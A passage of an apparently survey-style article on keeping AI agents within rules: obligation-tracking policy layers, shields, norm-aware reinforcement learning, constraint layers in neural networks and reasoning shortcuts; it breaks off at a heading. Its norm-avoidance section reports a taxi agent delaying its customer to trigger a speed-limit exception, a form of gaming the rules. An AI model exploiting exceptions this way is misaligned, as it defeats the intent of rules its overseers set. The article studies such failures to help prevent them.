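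2. It may make one if it presents approval from a named treasury authority. A priority rule puts this permission above the prohibition.
3. The permission carries a duty to file a report with the US financial-crime regulator within 15 days.
4. If the other party belongs to a legally exempt class, a dispensation waives the duty to report. Another priority rule puts the dispensation above the duty.

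The dispensation does not affect whether the payment may go ahead, but only what the agent has to do afterwards.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish between issuing an obligation and discharging it. Issuing is deterministic because the layer registers the duty before the agent receives the result of its action, regardless of what the language model does next. Discharging the duty depends on the agent, so the layer can only track the deadline and keep records for an audit. In the table's terms, this is a duty with a clock deadline and a monitor that reports violations. If the escalation procedure itself notified the officer, the layer would be performing the duty.

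The installation is described as permitted only if the agent accepts the duty to notify. But in the process described, the agent receives that duty along with the result, after the software is installed. An agent that would refuse to notify anyone can therefore still install the software.

The layer also needs evidence that the agent has fulfilled its obligation. Joshi and colleagues propose having the officer's system issue a signed receipt. *TraceGrant* (2026), another framework for language-model agents, marks each obligation as pending, active, verified or waived. It marks an obligation verified only after there is accepted evidence or a valid execution result.

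The experimental evidence for AgenticRei is thin. In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including less than 1 millisecond for the reasoning engine's query. This is fast enough to check every action. But the system is a prototype that simulates credential verification, and its integration with production agent software is unfinished. The rest of the evidence is five worked policies. No experiment measured how often agents fulfil the duties they receive.

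Joshi and colleagues also claim that current production engines such as Cedar and Rego cannot express most of these policies. They concede that both can express basic permissions and prohibitions, and that policy writers can imitate an obligation with a separate rule that checks whether the required event happened. They call this a workaround, but they don't implement the same policies in all three languages to compare them.

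The claim is too strong if "express" means reaching the same decisions. A prohibition on high-value payments "unless the treasury authority has approved" permits and blocks the same payments as a general prohibition with a higher-priority permission for approved payments. A Rego policy can also return structured data, such as a list of duties, along with its decision. Cedar returns only a decision to allow or deny, so the surrounding program would have to add the duties.

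The claim is more convincing as a point about convenience and accountability. AgenticRei represents duties, waivers and priorities as separate objects that an auditor can inspect and a higher authority can control. Like Cedar and Rego, AgenticRei's reasoning engine does not track deadlines by itself. It relies on an outside component, and engineers could attach a similar one to Rego.

### Steering a policy towards a required event

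A layer can also make a required action more likely each time the agent could take it but doesn't. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for liveness requirements such as "keep returning to the charging station". The shield works with any trained policy that gives probabilities over actions.

Before the run, an algorithm analyses a graph of which states can follow which. It identifies unsafe actions, actions that the agent must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions that lead towards the required event. During the run, the shield gives unsafe actions a probability of zero. For each group of helpful actions, it counts how many times the agent has had the chance to take one since it last did. If this count is n and the policy gives a helpful action probability p, the shield raises it to

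p + γn

It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ, and rescales again. The enforcement parameter γ sets how quickly the pressure builds, and operators can change it during the run.

Suppose a robot at a junction turns towards its charger with probability 0.1 and drives on with probability 0.9. If γ is 0.1, the probability of turning rises to 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 after five missed chances and to 1.1/2 = 0.55 after ten. If θ is 0.05, then after 170 missed chances the shield blocks driving on, so the robot must turn. If γ is 1, this happens after 17 missed chances.

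Anand and colleagues proved that the shielded agent meets the requirement from every state where this is possible. Depending on the version, the guarantee holds in every run or with probability 1. This does not contradict Schneider's result, because the shield has a model of the environment and changes which actions the agent chooses. In the model, the agent also always takes another action, so it cannot avoid the obligation by stopping. The shield needs a correct graph but not the transition probabilities.

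The guarantee sets no deadline and often adds little. If every state is reachable from every other, a policy that gives every action some chance will eventually reach the charger even without a shield. Anand and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that such visits may be extremely rare. In practice, their shield helps by making the visits more frequent.

The tests used 383 random grid worlds, ranging from 5 by 5 to 13 by 13 cells, with 100,000 steps in each. The shielded robot visited the required region much more often than a robot whose policy was made more random, at a similar average reward. Raising γ increased the number of visits but reduced the reward, especially when the required region was far from the rewarding one. The tests did not include the closest existing shields because those tools were not accessible.

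They also used the shield in LunarLander, a standard simulation in which a policy lands a spacecraft. They trained a policy to land safely anywhere, then added a shield that required it to land on the pad. They provide recordings of the landings but report no success rate.

A change in the environment can make a required event impossible. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that revises its specification during the run. It is designed to keep the original goals achievable and to weaken them only as much as necessary. In tests on a mine-pump controller and the game *Seaquest*, agents with this shield kept near-optimal rewards and complied perfectly with the logical specification. But a weaker goal is easier to meet, so people still need to check which obligations the shield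 has relaxed.

### Preventing violations or punishing them

Researchers in multi-agent systems have long distinguished regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, from sanctioning, which allows the violation but penalizes it. A ticket barrier regiments the rule that passengers must have tickets, while an inspector enforces it by fining passengers who don't have one.

Governors and shields that block actions are forms of regimentation, which suits prohibitions. When an obligation has a clock deadline and the layer cannot fulfil it itself, regimentation is possible only if the layer can block whatever triggers the obligation. Otherwise, the only option is to detect the violation and respond, which AgenticRei's deadline tracking and escalation could support. Sanctions cannot enforce an obligation with no deadline either, because an inspector can never show that the agent has violated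 it.

Sanctions leave room for justified violations. A ticket barrier stops a paramedic who has no ticket, but an inspector can let the paramedic through. Joshi and colleagues describe AOPL-P, a policy language that attaches penalties to rules. An agent using it weighs the penalties against the value of its goal, and may deliberately break a rule when the stakes are high. The normative supervisor also compares violations, using its lesser-evil score, but it imposes no penalty afterwards.

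A sanction deters an agent only if the agent's choices respond to it. A planner that includes penalties in its calculations will respond, but a learned policy that has stopped training will keep making the same choices regardless of penalties. For such a policy, the penalty has to be part of training, or the sanction has to fall on the people who deploy it.

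## Training the policy on the rules, and norm avoidance

A rule layer added after training can leave a policy stuck, as happened to Pac-Man under the "cautious" norms, because the policy's Q-values don't reflect the new rule. Suppose a robot has learned to reach its charger through a doorway, and a new filter then forbids using that doorway. The Q-values along the approach still include the reward for reaching the charger, so the robot can keep stepping back from the doorway and returning to it forever, even if another route exists.

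If the rule had applied during training, the Q-values on the approach would have fallen and the robot could have learned the other route. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to bring norms into learning.

### Penalties from a theorem prover

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses the normative supervisor as a source of training signals. Each time the learner takes action a in state s, the supervisor combines the current facts with the norms, and the theorem prover checks whether they forbid a. The learner then receives a second reward, separate from the score:

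R_N(s, a) = −1 if the prover derives that a is forbidden, and 0 otherwise

Nobody has to decide by hand which moves deserve a penalty, because the prover works this out from the norms, exceptions and constitutive rules. The learner keeps two sets of estimates: Qₓ for the score and Q_N for future penalties. It can combine them in two ways:

- **Weighted sum.** It takes the action with the highest Qₓ + w·Q_N, for some weight w.
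- **Lexicographic ranking.** It keeps only the actions with the highest Q_N and takes the one among them with the highest Qₓ. Compliance always comes before reward.

Under the ranking, the size of the penalty makes no difference. Changing it from −1 to −10 multiplies every policy's expected penalty by ten, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged. In the weighted sum, the size does matter, and it is set by the weight w. If a compliant policy exists, some value of w makes the best compliant policy optimal. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's proof, which concerns the ranking of all policies, not just the best one.

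The experiments used the miniature Pac-Man maze with one ghost. The policies trained for 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games:

| Trained on | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Score and norms | No | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Score and norms | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

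The weighted sum and the ranking led to the same policy. Training on the norms reversed most of the decline in Pac-Man's play that the supervisor had caused, but without the supervisor Pac-Man still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. The single ghost eaten in the last row was another power-pellet accident.

The full-size maze has too many states for a table of Q-values, so the learner estimated Q-values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts nearby. The strict ranking failed here because Pac-Man stayed where it started, where it could not break a rule. With the weighted sum, it ate about 34 ghosts in 1,000 games, against 43 with the supervisor alone and 21 with both. The difference between 34 and 43 could be chance, but the combination does seem better, probably because the trained policy learns to avoid some of the positions where scared ghosts trap it.

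Another test added explicit permission to eat the blue ghost. The trained policy avoided both ghosts anyway, because its features did not distinguish their colours. With a separate feature for each ghost, it ate 813 blue ghosts in 1,000 games, but also 20 orange ones. The score-only policy ate no orange ghosts when run with the supervisor. A filter needs the relevant distinction only in its own facts, but a policy trained on the rules also needs it in its inputs.

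### Counting violations when some are unavoidable

The penalty is the same for every forbidden action, so it does not help the policy choose when every action is forbidden. In the merchant game, a merchant trained with the penalty took the right route, but in the one dangerous area it could not avoid, it fought its attackers instead of handing over its goods as the norms require. Every action there broke the ban on entering danger, so fighting brought the same penalty as handing over the goods, and fighting let the merchant keep them.

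Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, therefore adds a violation count, VC(s, a). It is the number of unmet obligations that the prover finds when the agent takes action a in state s. The policy then chooses in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions with the highest Q_N.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions with the lowest VC.
3. Among these, it takes the action with the highest Qₓ.

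Fighting now counts as two violations and handing over the goods as one, so the merchant negotiates. On another map, avoiding the second dangerous area would have forced the merchant through two other dangerous areas. The trained merchant chose to enter the second area and broke the norm fewer times overall. A supervisor that checks one move at a time would have blocked that move.

Neufeld proved that the three-stage policy minimises

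E[Σ γᵗ · (1 − compl(sₜ, aₜ))]

where compl is 1 if a step breaks no norm and 0 if it breaks any. The formula counts steps with violations, so a step that breaks five norms costs no more than a step that breaks one. The violation count only settles ties. The discount factor also makes later violations cheaper. If γ is 0.9, two violations that are at least seven steps away cost less than one violation now, since 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96. For tasks that always end, Alcaraz recommends setting γ to 1 when estimating violations, so that distant but inevitable ones count in full.

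Calling the prover at every training step is slow, so Neufeld calculates the violation count in advance for every combination of relevant facts and actions and stores the results in a table called a normative filter. Building the table for the merchant game took about half a second. With it, 3,000 training episodes took 21 milliseconds instead of 4.5 seconds. The table doubles in size with each additional fact, so the method suits small sets of norms.

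### Restraining bolts

The prover evaluates one step at a time, so it cannot handle a duty with a deadline. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan handle such duties in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* by using automata as memory. Each norm has a formula that describes its violation, written in a version of temporal logic for finite runs. As in a shield, an automaton tracks the formula, and it reaches a final state when the agent breaks the norm.

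Suppose the merchant has to reach the market before sunset. The automaton starts tracking this duty while the merchant is at home. If the merchant reaches the market first, the duty is over. If the sun sets first, the automaton enters its final state. The learner receives the state of every automaton along with the state of the game, so its Q-values can depend on which duties are pending. Its reward at each step is

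R′ = R(s, a) − Σ rᵢ

where the sum covers the norms whose automata reach a final state at that step, and rᵢ is the penalty for norm i.

The original restraining bolt, by De Giacomo and colleagues, rewarded an agent for satisfying formulas. With conditional norms, this can make the agent stall, because it is rewarded for complying at every step where the condition is false. In the 2024 paper's example, cutting wood is banned, each compliant step earns a reward of r, and γ is 0.9. r has to be more than 103 for the merchant to give up the profit from the wood. But the merchant can also stay in a dangerous area and make 15 hopeless attempts to escape, collecting r each time, and r has to be less than 60 for it to leave and do its job. No value of r meets both conditions. If the agent instead loses points for violations, it gains nothing by waiting.

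The automaton resets after each violation so that it also penalizes the next one. Without the reset, a merchant that had already passed through one dangerous area would have no reason to avoid another. When an exception applies, a second automaton restores the lost points. In one test, the merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood but got them back if it was carrying none at the time, and it cut wood exactly once.

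The researchers found these penalties by trial and error. A 2025 follow-up by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, ranks the norms and uses an algorithm to calculate the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. The optimal policy then provably minimises the discounted number of violations of the highest-ranked norm, then of the next one, and so on.

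In one test, reaching the market before sunset ranked above avoiding dangerous areas. With only the ban on dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out, because every route to the market crossed a dangerous area. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second. The algorithm set the penalty at 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The less important norm needed the larger penalty, which would be hard to guess when setting the numbers by hand. The calculation took about two and a half hours for this small map, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of states.

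Each norm in this version has its own Q-function, so operators can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero, without retraining the policy. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues extended restraining bolts to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks instead of tables.

### What is lost without a filter

The proofs behind these methods apply only to the optimal policy, which training seldom reaches, and without a filter nothing corrects the remaining errors. In the miniature maze, the count was 142 ghosts without a filter and 1 with it.

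A trained policy's compliance depends on whether the rules and facts were correct during training, how well the policy learned, and whether its training covered situations like the current one. The last two are hard to check. Changing the norms usually requires more training, and the policy keeps no record of why it selects an action. Q_N estimates the number of future violations but does not identify the norms involved. Neufeld suggests rerunning the prover whenever the policy violates a norm, to produce a report. This restores some transparency but does not prevent the violation.

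In the Pac-Man experiments, training the policy on the norms and keeping the supervisor worked best. The supervisor blocks violations that the policy could have avoided, and training teaches the policy to plan around the rules and to stay out of positions where every move is forbidden.

### Letting stakeholders argue about a norm

The methods so far start from one agreed set of norms and exceptions. In practice, a taxi company and the police may disagree about when a taxi can stop on the road. Alcaraz's architecture, π-NoCCHIO, represents each stakeholder by an "avatar", which is a stored set of the arguments that this stakeholder would make. After each action, a component called the judge holds a debate about every norm:

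1. A labelling function turns the new state into facts.
2. The avatars turn the facts into arguments. The norm itself is also an argument.
3. The judge accepts every argument that has no attackers and rejects the arguments that these attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and continues until nothing changes.
4. If the norm is among the accepted arguments and the agent has not complied with it, the learner receives −1.

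If two arguments attack each other, a fixed ranking of the stakeholders can decide between them.

Suppose a taxi has stopped on the road beside an almost empty car park. The norm forbids stopping on the road. The company's avatar attacks this norm by arguing that a taxi may stop briefly for customers. The police avatar attacks that argument by pointing out that there is parking nearby. Nothing attacks the police argument, so the judge accepts it and rejects the company's. The ban therefore stands, and the taxi receives −1.

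The learner first minimizes expected violations and then maximizes expected reward, as in the lexicographic method. In Alcaraz's example, a taxi gets 100 points for picking up a customer at the roadside and 80 for driving to the parking space at 70 km/h, but both actions break a norm. Driving there at 50 km/h gets 60 points and driving at 30 km/h gets 40, and neither breaks a norm. The taxi therefore drives to the parking space at 50 km/h.

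A strict ranking can reject an action because of a tiny error in the estimates. Alcaraz's alternative, δ-lexicographic selection, keeps every action whose expected violations are within δ of the lowest. If δ is 0.3, the agent will accept 0.2 expected violations to increase its reward from 10 to 15, but not one expected violation for a reward of 20. The tolerance applies separately to each decision, so small risks can add up over a run, as they can under a shield's risk threshold.

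Alcaraz tested both versions on a 10-by-10 grid, where a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a building. The norms forbid speeding, driving on the pavement, and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi committed no violations and scored 77 of a possible 79 points. In another test, an operator could randomly cancel the exceptions to the speed limit, and the taxi learned to obey these instructions. On a map with a shortcut across the pavement, the strict version obeyed the ban, while the version with a tolerance of one violation took the shortcut. Alcaraz judged each final policy by watching a separate run and compared the two versions only with each other, so the results show that the design can work but do not measure how often it fails.

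Once training is over, the operator can remove the avatars, which keeps the stakeholders' private information out of the vehicle but leaves nothing to check the taxi's actions in normal operation. Investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident to find out which norms applied.

### Norm avoidance

In one version of the taxi test, the taxi lost no points for waiting without a passenger. The speed limit had an exception for late customers, and the rules treated a customer as late if the taxi had a passenger on board in the evening. The taxi learned to wait until evening to pick up its passenger, and then to drive fast. It earned the maximum of 140.5 points without violating any rule. Picking up and delivering the passenger earned 145 points, and the taxi lost 1 point for each step with the passenger at normal speed or 0.5 at high speed. The total is therefore consistent with a trip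 of nine fast steps. The same trip at normal speed would have earned 136 points, so delaying the customer gained the taxi at most 4.5 points.

Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, but the judge made no mistake here. The facts were correct, the exception applied, and the taxi broke no norm. The exception was meant to help customers who were running late, and the taxi triggered it by making its customer late.

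Three definitions in the thesis explain how this can happen. Applied to the speed limit, they are:

- **Compliance:** the taxi complies if it does not speed, whether or not an exception applies.
- **Defeat:** the norm is defeated if an exception to it applies.
- **Violation:** the taxi violates the norm if it speeds while the norm is not defeated.

A taxi that speeds with a late customer neither complies with the norm nor violates it. Methods that penalise only violations treat this taxi the same as one that keeps to the limit, so the policy can choose whichever behaviour brings more reward.

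Keeping a filter in place would not help, because every move the taxi made was allowed. Training on the norms may even make avoidance more likely, because a policy that loses points for violations can learn a long plan that ends in an exception, which a policy trained only on the score has no reason to look for. The "all-or-nothing" permission in Pac-Man created a similar opportunity, since one violation made all later ones allowed.

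However, many ways of escaping a norm are harmless. A driver who pulls into a parking bay before stopping is no longer subject to the ban on stopping on the road, and has done what the ban is meant to encourage. According to Alcaraz, the main difficulty is that a remedy has to catch avoidance without blocking acceptable behaviour.

Consider a tram that must keep to 30 km/h but may drive at 50 when it has at least 40 passengers, because a delay would then affect many people. It is at a stop with 35 on board, and more people are on their way. The rewards here are invented for illustration:

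| Option | Violations | Failures to comply | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now at 30 km/h | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Leave now at 50 km/h | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Wait for five more people, then drive at 50 km/h | 0 | 1 | 70 |

If the tram ranks violations first and reward second, it waits and then speeds. One remedy is to rank failures to comply between the two, which makes the tram leave at once and drive at 30. But this ranking is too strict if the tram counts every use of an exception as a failure.

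Alcaraz's test environments for norm avoidance vary three conditions, and each of them matters for the tram.

The first question is whether the agent or something else defeats the norm. Suppose another line breaks down and ten of its passengers board the tram. The tram did not cause the exception, so it should be free to use it. If avoiding failures to comply took priority over reward, the tram would still drive at 30, and the exception would have no effect.

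Another condition is whether the agent can reach its goal while complying fully. If a green light is too short for the tram to clear the junction at 30 km/h, the tram can only get through by using the exception. A tram that ranks compliance above reward would stay at the stop, where it cannot speed, like the Pac-Man that never left its starting position.

The environments also vary in whether the agent has a second goal that requires it to defeat the norm. For example, the tram may have to collect a school group at the next stop, which brings it to 40 passengers. The tram then causes the exception itself, but only because its task requires it.

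As the school group shows, asking whether the agent caused the exception is not enough. A better test might be to ask what the agent would have done if the exception did not exist. The tram would have had no reason to wait for five more people, so waiting should not entitle it to speed. It would still have collected the school group, so it may use the exception in that case. The test requires training a second policy without the exception and predicting where that policy would have led. A wrong prediction could excuse a tram that had waited to gain the exception, or penalise one that had only collected passengers as usual.

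Alcaraz describes the thesis's definition of norm avoidance as preliminary and its solution as partial, since it covers only agents that use reinforcement learning.

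## Constraint layers inside neural networks

A filter added after training can leave a policy stuck, and a policy trained on the rules can still break them once the filter is removed. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic, build the rules into the network so that it trains with them in place. They use three main methods. A loss term penalises the network during training for outputs that break a rule. An output layer corrects the network's outputs to satisfy the rule. A probabilistic logic shield lowers the probability of each action according to its risk. Only the output layer guarantees that the final output satisfies the rule, and the other two generally just make violations rarer.

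### Semantic loss

Neural networks learn by minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong their outputs are. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) adds a term for a logical formula. It treats each output as the probability that some statement is true and imagines drawing "true" or "false" for each statement independently. The semantic loss is then

−log P(the drawn values satisfy the formula)

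Suppose a network reads a traffic light, and the formula requires exactly one of red, yellow and green to be true. If the outputs are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, the probability that exactly one is true is 0.504 + 0.014 + 0.054 = 0.572, and the semantic loss is about 0.56. Outputs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 reduce the loss to 0.04. But 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 give the same low loss, even if the light is red. Because the semantic loss is low for any consistent answer, training has to combine it with an ordinary loss that rewards correct answers.

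*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the formula in a semantic loss has no effect after training. This makes the network fast and compact, but its outputs can still break the rule unless it reached a semantic loss of exactly zero in training. Even then, it may break the rule on new inputs.

A network can also satisfy a rule trivially, a problem that *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) calls a constraint satisfaction shortcut. For example, a network can satisfy "if there is a pedestrian, stop" by never reporting a pedestrian.

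### Layers that correct the output

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that adds a "Shield Layer" to the end of any network. Unlike the shields described earlier, it uses no model of the environment. The user supplies a file of rules, written as propositional formulas or linear inequalities, and the layer's outputs satisfy all of them whatever the input. For traffic lights, four rules are enough. One requires every light to have a colour, and the other three each forbid a light from having a particular pair of colours at once.

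One test used a road-event dataset with 243 logical rules. Without the constraint layer, a network labelled the same person as both a pedestrian and a cyclist, moving both towards the car and away from it. The layer makes such contradictions impossible. Using it in training also raised the average precision of the detections slightly, from 0.288 to 0.303. The low final score shows that a network's output can satisfy all 243 rules and still contain many mistakes.

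*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a more recent layer for outputs that take one of several values. If the most probable value is forbidden, the layer raises the probability of the most probable allowed value just above the others. For example, if a network gives yellow 0.3, red 0.5 and blue 0.2, but only yellow is allowed, the layer moves yellow and red to about 0.4 each, with yellow slightly higher.

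When a rule connects several outputs, the layer processes them in an order the user chooses. A preparatory step finds the early choices that would leave a later output with no allowed value, and the layer then avoids them.

The order in which a constraint layer processes the network's outputs can matter a great deal. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian, but the network's outputs favour both "pedestrian" and "go". If the layer processes the pedestrian output first, it keeps "pedestrian" and changes "go" to "stop". If it processes the action first, it keeps "go" and changes "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian". Both results satisfy the rule, but in the second case the car drives towards the pedestrian.

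Konathala and colleagues tested the layer on maps from the game Warcraft II, where a network has to find the path with the lowest total weight from one corner to the opposite corner. A path is valid if it is connected, stays on the map and reaches the goal.

| Use of the layer | Valid, 12×12 map | Cheapest, 12×12 | Valid, 30×30 map | Cheapest, 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
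| In training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| In training and afterwards | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from having the layer when the network runs. A network trained with the layer but run without it did little better than one that never had it. One possible reason is that the layer corrects the network's mistakes during training, so the network learns less about avoiding them. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues saw something similar when they removed shields from trained policies.

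On the large map, every path the layer produced was valid, but almost 88% were not optimal. The layer was the only method tested that guaranteed valid paths on a map of this size. Three other exact methods ran out of time, and the approximate methods that finished produced valid paths less than 7% of the time. The layer's preparatory step can take exponentially longer as more outputs depend on each other.

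Other layers constrain numbers, such as a steering angle. *HardNet* (2024) handles linear limits. If the angle must stay between −10 and 10 degrees and the network outputs 14, the layer subtracts 4. *Pinet* (2025) handles convex constraints, where any point between two allowed points is also allowed. Avoiding an obstacle is not a convex constraint, because a car can pass on the left or the right but not through the middle. *ShardNet* (2026) handles such cases by dividing the allowed outputs into several convex regions and using a classification network to help place the output in one of them. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) constrains whole probability distributions, for example by giving zero probability to every position outside the walkable area of a map.

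*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) applies HardNet to a learned policy that chooses among 8,640 courses of action. Here the layer sets the probability of every uncertified course to zero and rescales the other probabilities, so the policy cannot choose an uncertified course. However, a separate component decides which courses to certify, and if it certifies a dangerous one, the policy can still choose it.

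### Probabilistic logic shields

A hard layer needs a yes-or-no answer about each action, but a sensor may give only a probability that there is an obstacle ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) uses such probabilities directly, with safety rules written in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts and rules can have probabilities. In the paper's example, there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. The probability that accelerating is safe is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

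The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / Σ π(a′ | s) · P(safe | s, a′)

The sum runs over all available actions a′. Suppose a policy accelerates with probability 0.7 and brakes with probability 0.3, and the probabilities that these actions are safe are 0.2 and 0.9:

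| Action | Old probability | Probability safe | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14/0.41 ≈ 0.34 |
| Brake | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.27/0.41 ≈ 0.66 |

The probability of acting safely rises from 41% to about 66%. But the car still accelerates about a third of the time, even though always braking would be safe 90% of the time. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that occasionally allowing unsafe actions lets agents learn from them.

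Yang and colleagues proved that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original, according to the safety probabilities. How much it helps depends on how much those probabilities differ between actions. If every action has a 20% chance of being safe, multiplying by the safety probabilities shrinks every action's probability by the same factor, and rescaling restores the original policy. The shield rules out an action only if its probability of being safe is zero. If every safety probability is 0 or 1 and at least one available action is safe, the shield becomes a hard filter.

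The formula is differentiable, so training can calculate how a small change in the network would affect the shielded policy, and the network can learn with the shield in place. Yang and colleagues also add a semantic loss, −log P(safe | s), because the policy could otherwise learn to favour risky actions that bring high rewards.

The experiments covered two grid games and a car-racing game, with five runs per setting. With noisy sensors, the method led to 51% fewer violations during training than an unshielded learner and 25% fewer than a shield that rejects unsafe actions outright. In the racing game, the rejecting shield led to 18% more violations than no shield at all, even with perfect sensors. The sensors did not capture the car's inertia, so an action could pass the shield's check and still take the car onto the grass.

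Looking further ahead reduces violations, but computation time rises steeply. In a Pac-Man-like game, checking three steps ahead instead of one reduced the normalised violation score from 0.82 to 0.57. Evaluating the logic program took 0.01 seconds for one step, 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four.

### Shielding longer courses of action

In November 2026, Ascari and colleagues proposed Probabilistic Option Shielding, which looks further ahead without modelling every future step. An "option" is a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as "drive north to the next intersection". A high-level policy chooses an option, which controls the agent until the option ends.

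If an option takes three steps and each is safe with probability 0.9, the whole option is safe with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. In general, the number of steps and the states along the way are uncertain, so the method averages over them:

P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o))]

Here β(s′) is the probability that option o ends in the next state s′. If the option ends there, only the safety of the current step counts. If it continues, the safety of the current step is multiplied by the safety of the remaining steps.

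Calculating this average exactly would require a transition model, so a learned function called a critic estimates it from experience. After each step, the critic moves its estimate towards the value that the formula gives for the state the agent reached, much as Q-learning updates its estimates of reward. The shield then reweights the options with the same formula that Yang and colleagues use for single actions.

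The tests used LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. An agent has to reach a goal, but in about half the episodes it is "school time" and pedestrians block the shortest route. The large map also has a military zone that is always forbidden. On a smaller map, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so it may fail to turn in time to avoid a pedestrian. Each of the four options takes the agent to the next intersection in one direction.

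On the large map, a critic trained in advance led to almost no violations. A critic that learned alongside the policy reduced violations by 87% compared with unshielded options, and by 83% compared with a method that adjusts the penalty for violations during training. In tuning runs, the penalty method resulted in about 770 violations, so an 83% reduction would leave roughly 130. With the original one-step shield, the agent committed few violations on this map but never learned to reach the goal.

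Both shields solved the smaller map, so they can be compared directly. The option shield reduced violations by 98% with a critic trained in advance and by 75% with one that learned during the run. The 75% figure is more relevant to a machine that cannot collect experience beforehand.

Ascari and colleagues obtained these results under favourable conditions, as they supplied the options by hand, assumed the rules were correct and gave the shield noise-free sensor readings. The guarantee is also weaker than it appears from the formula, because the shield reweights options using the critic's estimates, which may be wrong.

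### Right answers from wrong concepts

All these methods apply rules to concepts such as "pedestrian" and "red light", so the system has to identify these concepts in an image. Neuro-symbolic systems often train a network to do this without concept labels, because these are expensive. The network receives only the correct final answer, such as "stop", and has to learn concepts that lead to it under the rules.

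A neural network may learn the wrong concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato et al., 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. For example, suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that swaps the two concepts still gives the right answer every time.

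The mistake becomes dangerous if someone installs the same network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency but still requires it to stop for pedestrians:

| In the road scene | Concepts the network reports | Action under the old rule | Emergency action | Correct emergency action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | **Go** | Stop |
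| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | **Stop** | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |

Under the old rule, the network's actions are correct in every row, so testing its accuracy cannot reveal the swap. More data of the same kind would not help, even if it covered every combination of pedestrians and lights with no labelling errors. The new rule exposes the swap because it treats the two concepts differently.

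A hard constraint layer does not prevent this. When the ambulance drives at a pedestrian, its action satisfies the emergency rule, given the concepts that the network outputs. This undermines a major advantage of separate rule layers, the ability to change the norms without retraining. Changing the norms worked in Pac-Man because the game program supplied the correct facts.

Shortcuts also make explanations and proofs misleading. In the example, the explanation for the car's stop would be a red light when the actual reason was a pedestrian. Someone could prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would be about red lights.

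Whether a shortcut is possible depends partly on the rules. Suppose two concepts, C₁ and C₂, are each 0 or 1. If the answer is 2C₁ + C₂, each of the four combinations gives a different answer, so a network that always answers correctly must have both concepts right. If the answer is "C₁ or C₂", three combinations give the same answer, so the network can confuse them and still answer correctly. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proved that deciding whether a set of rules excludes all shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

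A possible shortcut does not always appear in practice. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained networks to do arithmetic with images of handwritten digits and found 94 shortcuts, cases where a network got the right answer from the wrong digits. All were multiplication problems with the answer 0, since misreading one digit does not change the answer if the other is 0. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played this role instead, all the shortcuts occurred with 7. Twelve other answers also allowed shortcuts in theory, but the networks took none of them.

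### Finding and preventing shortcuts

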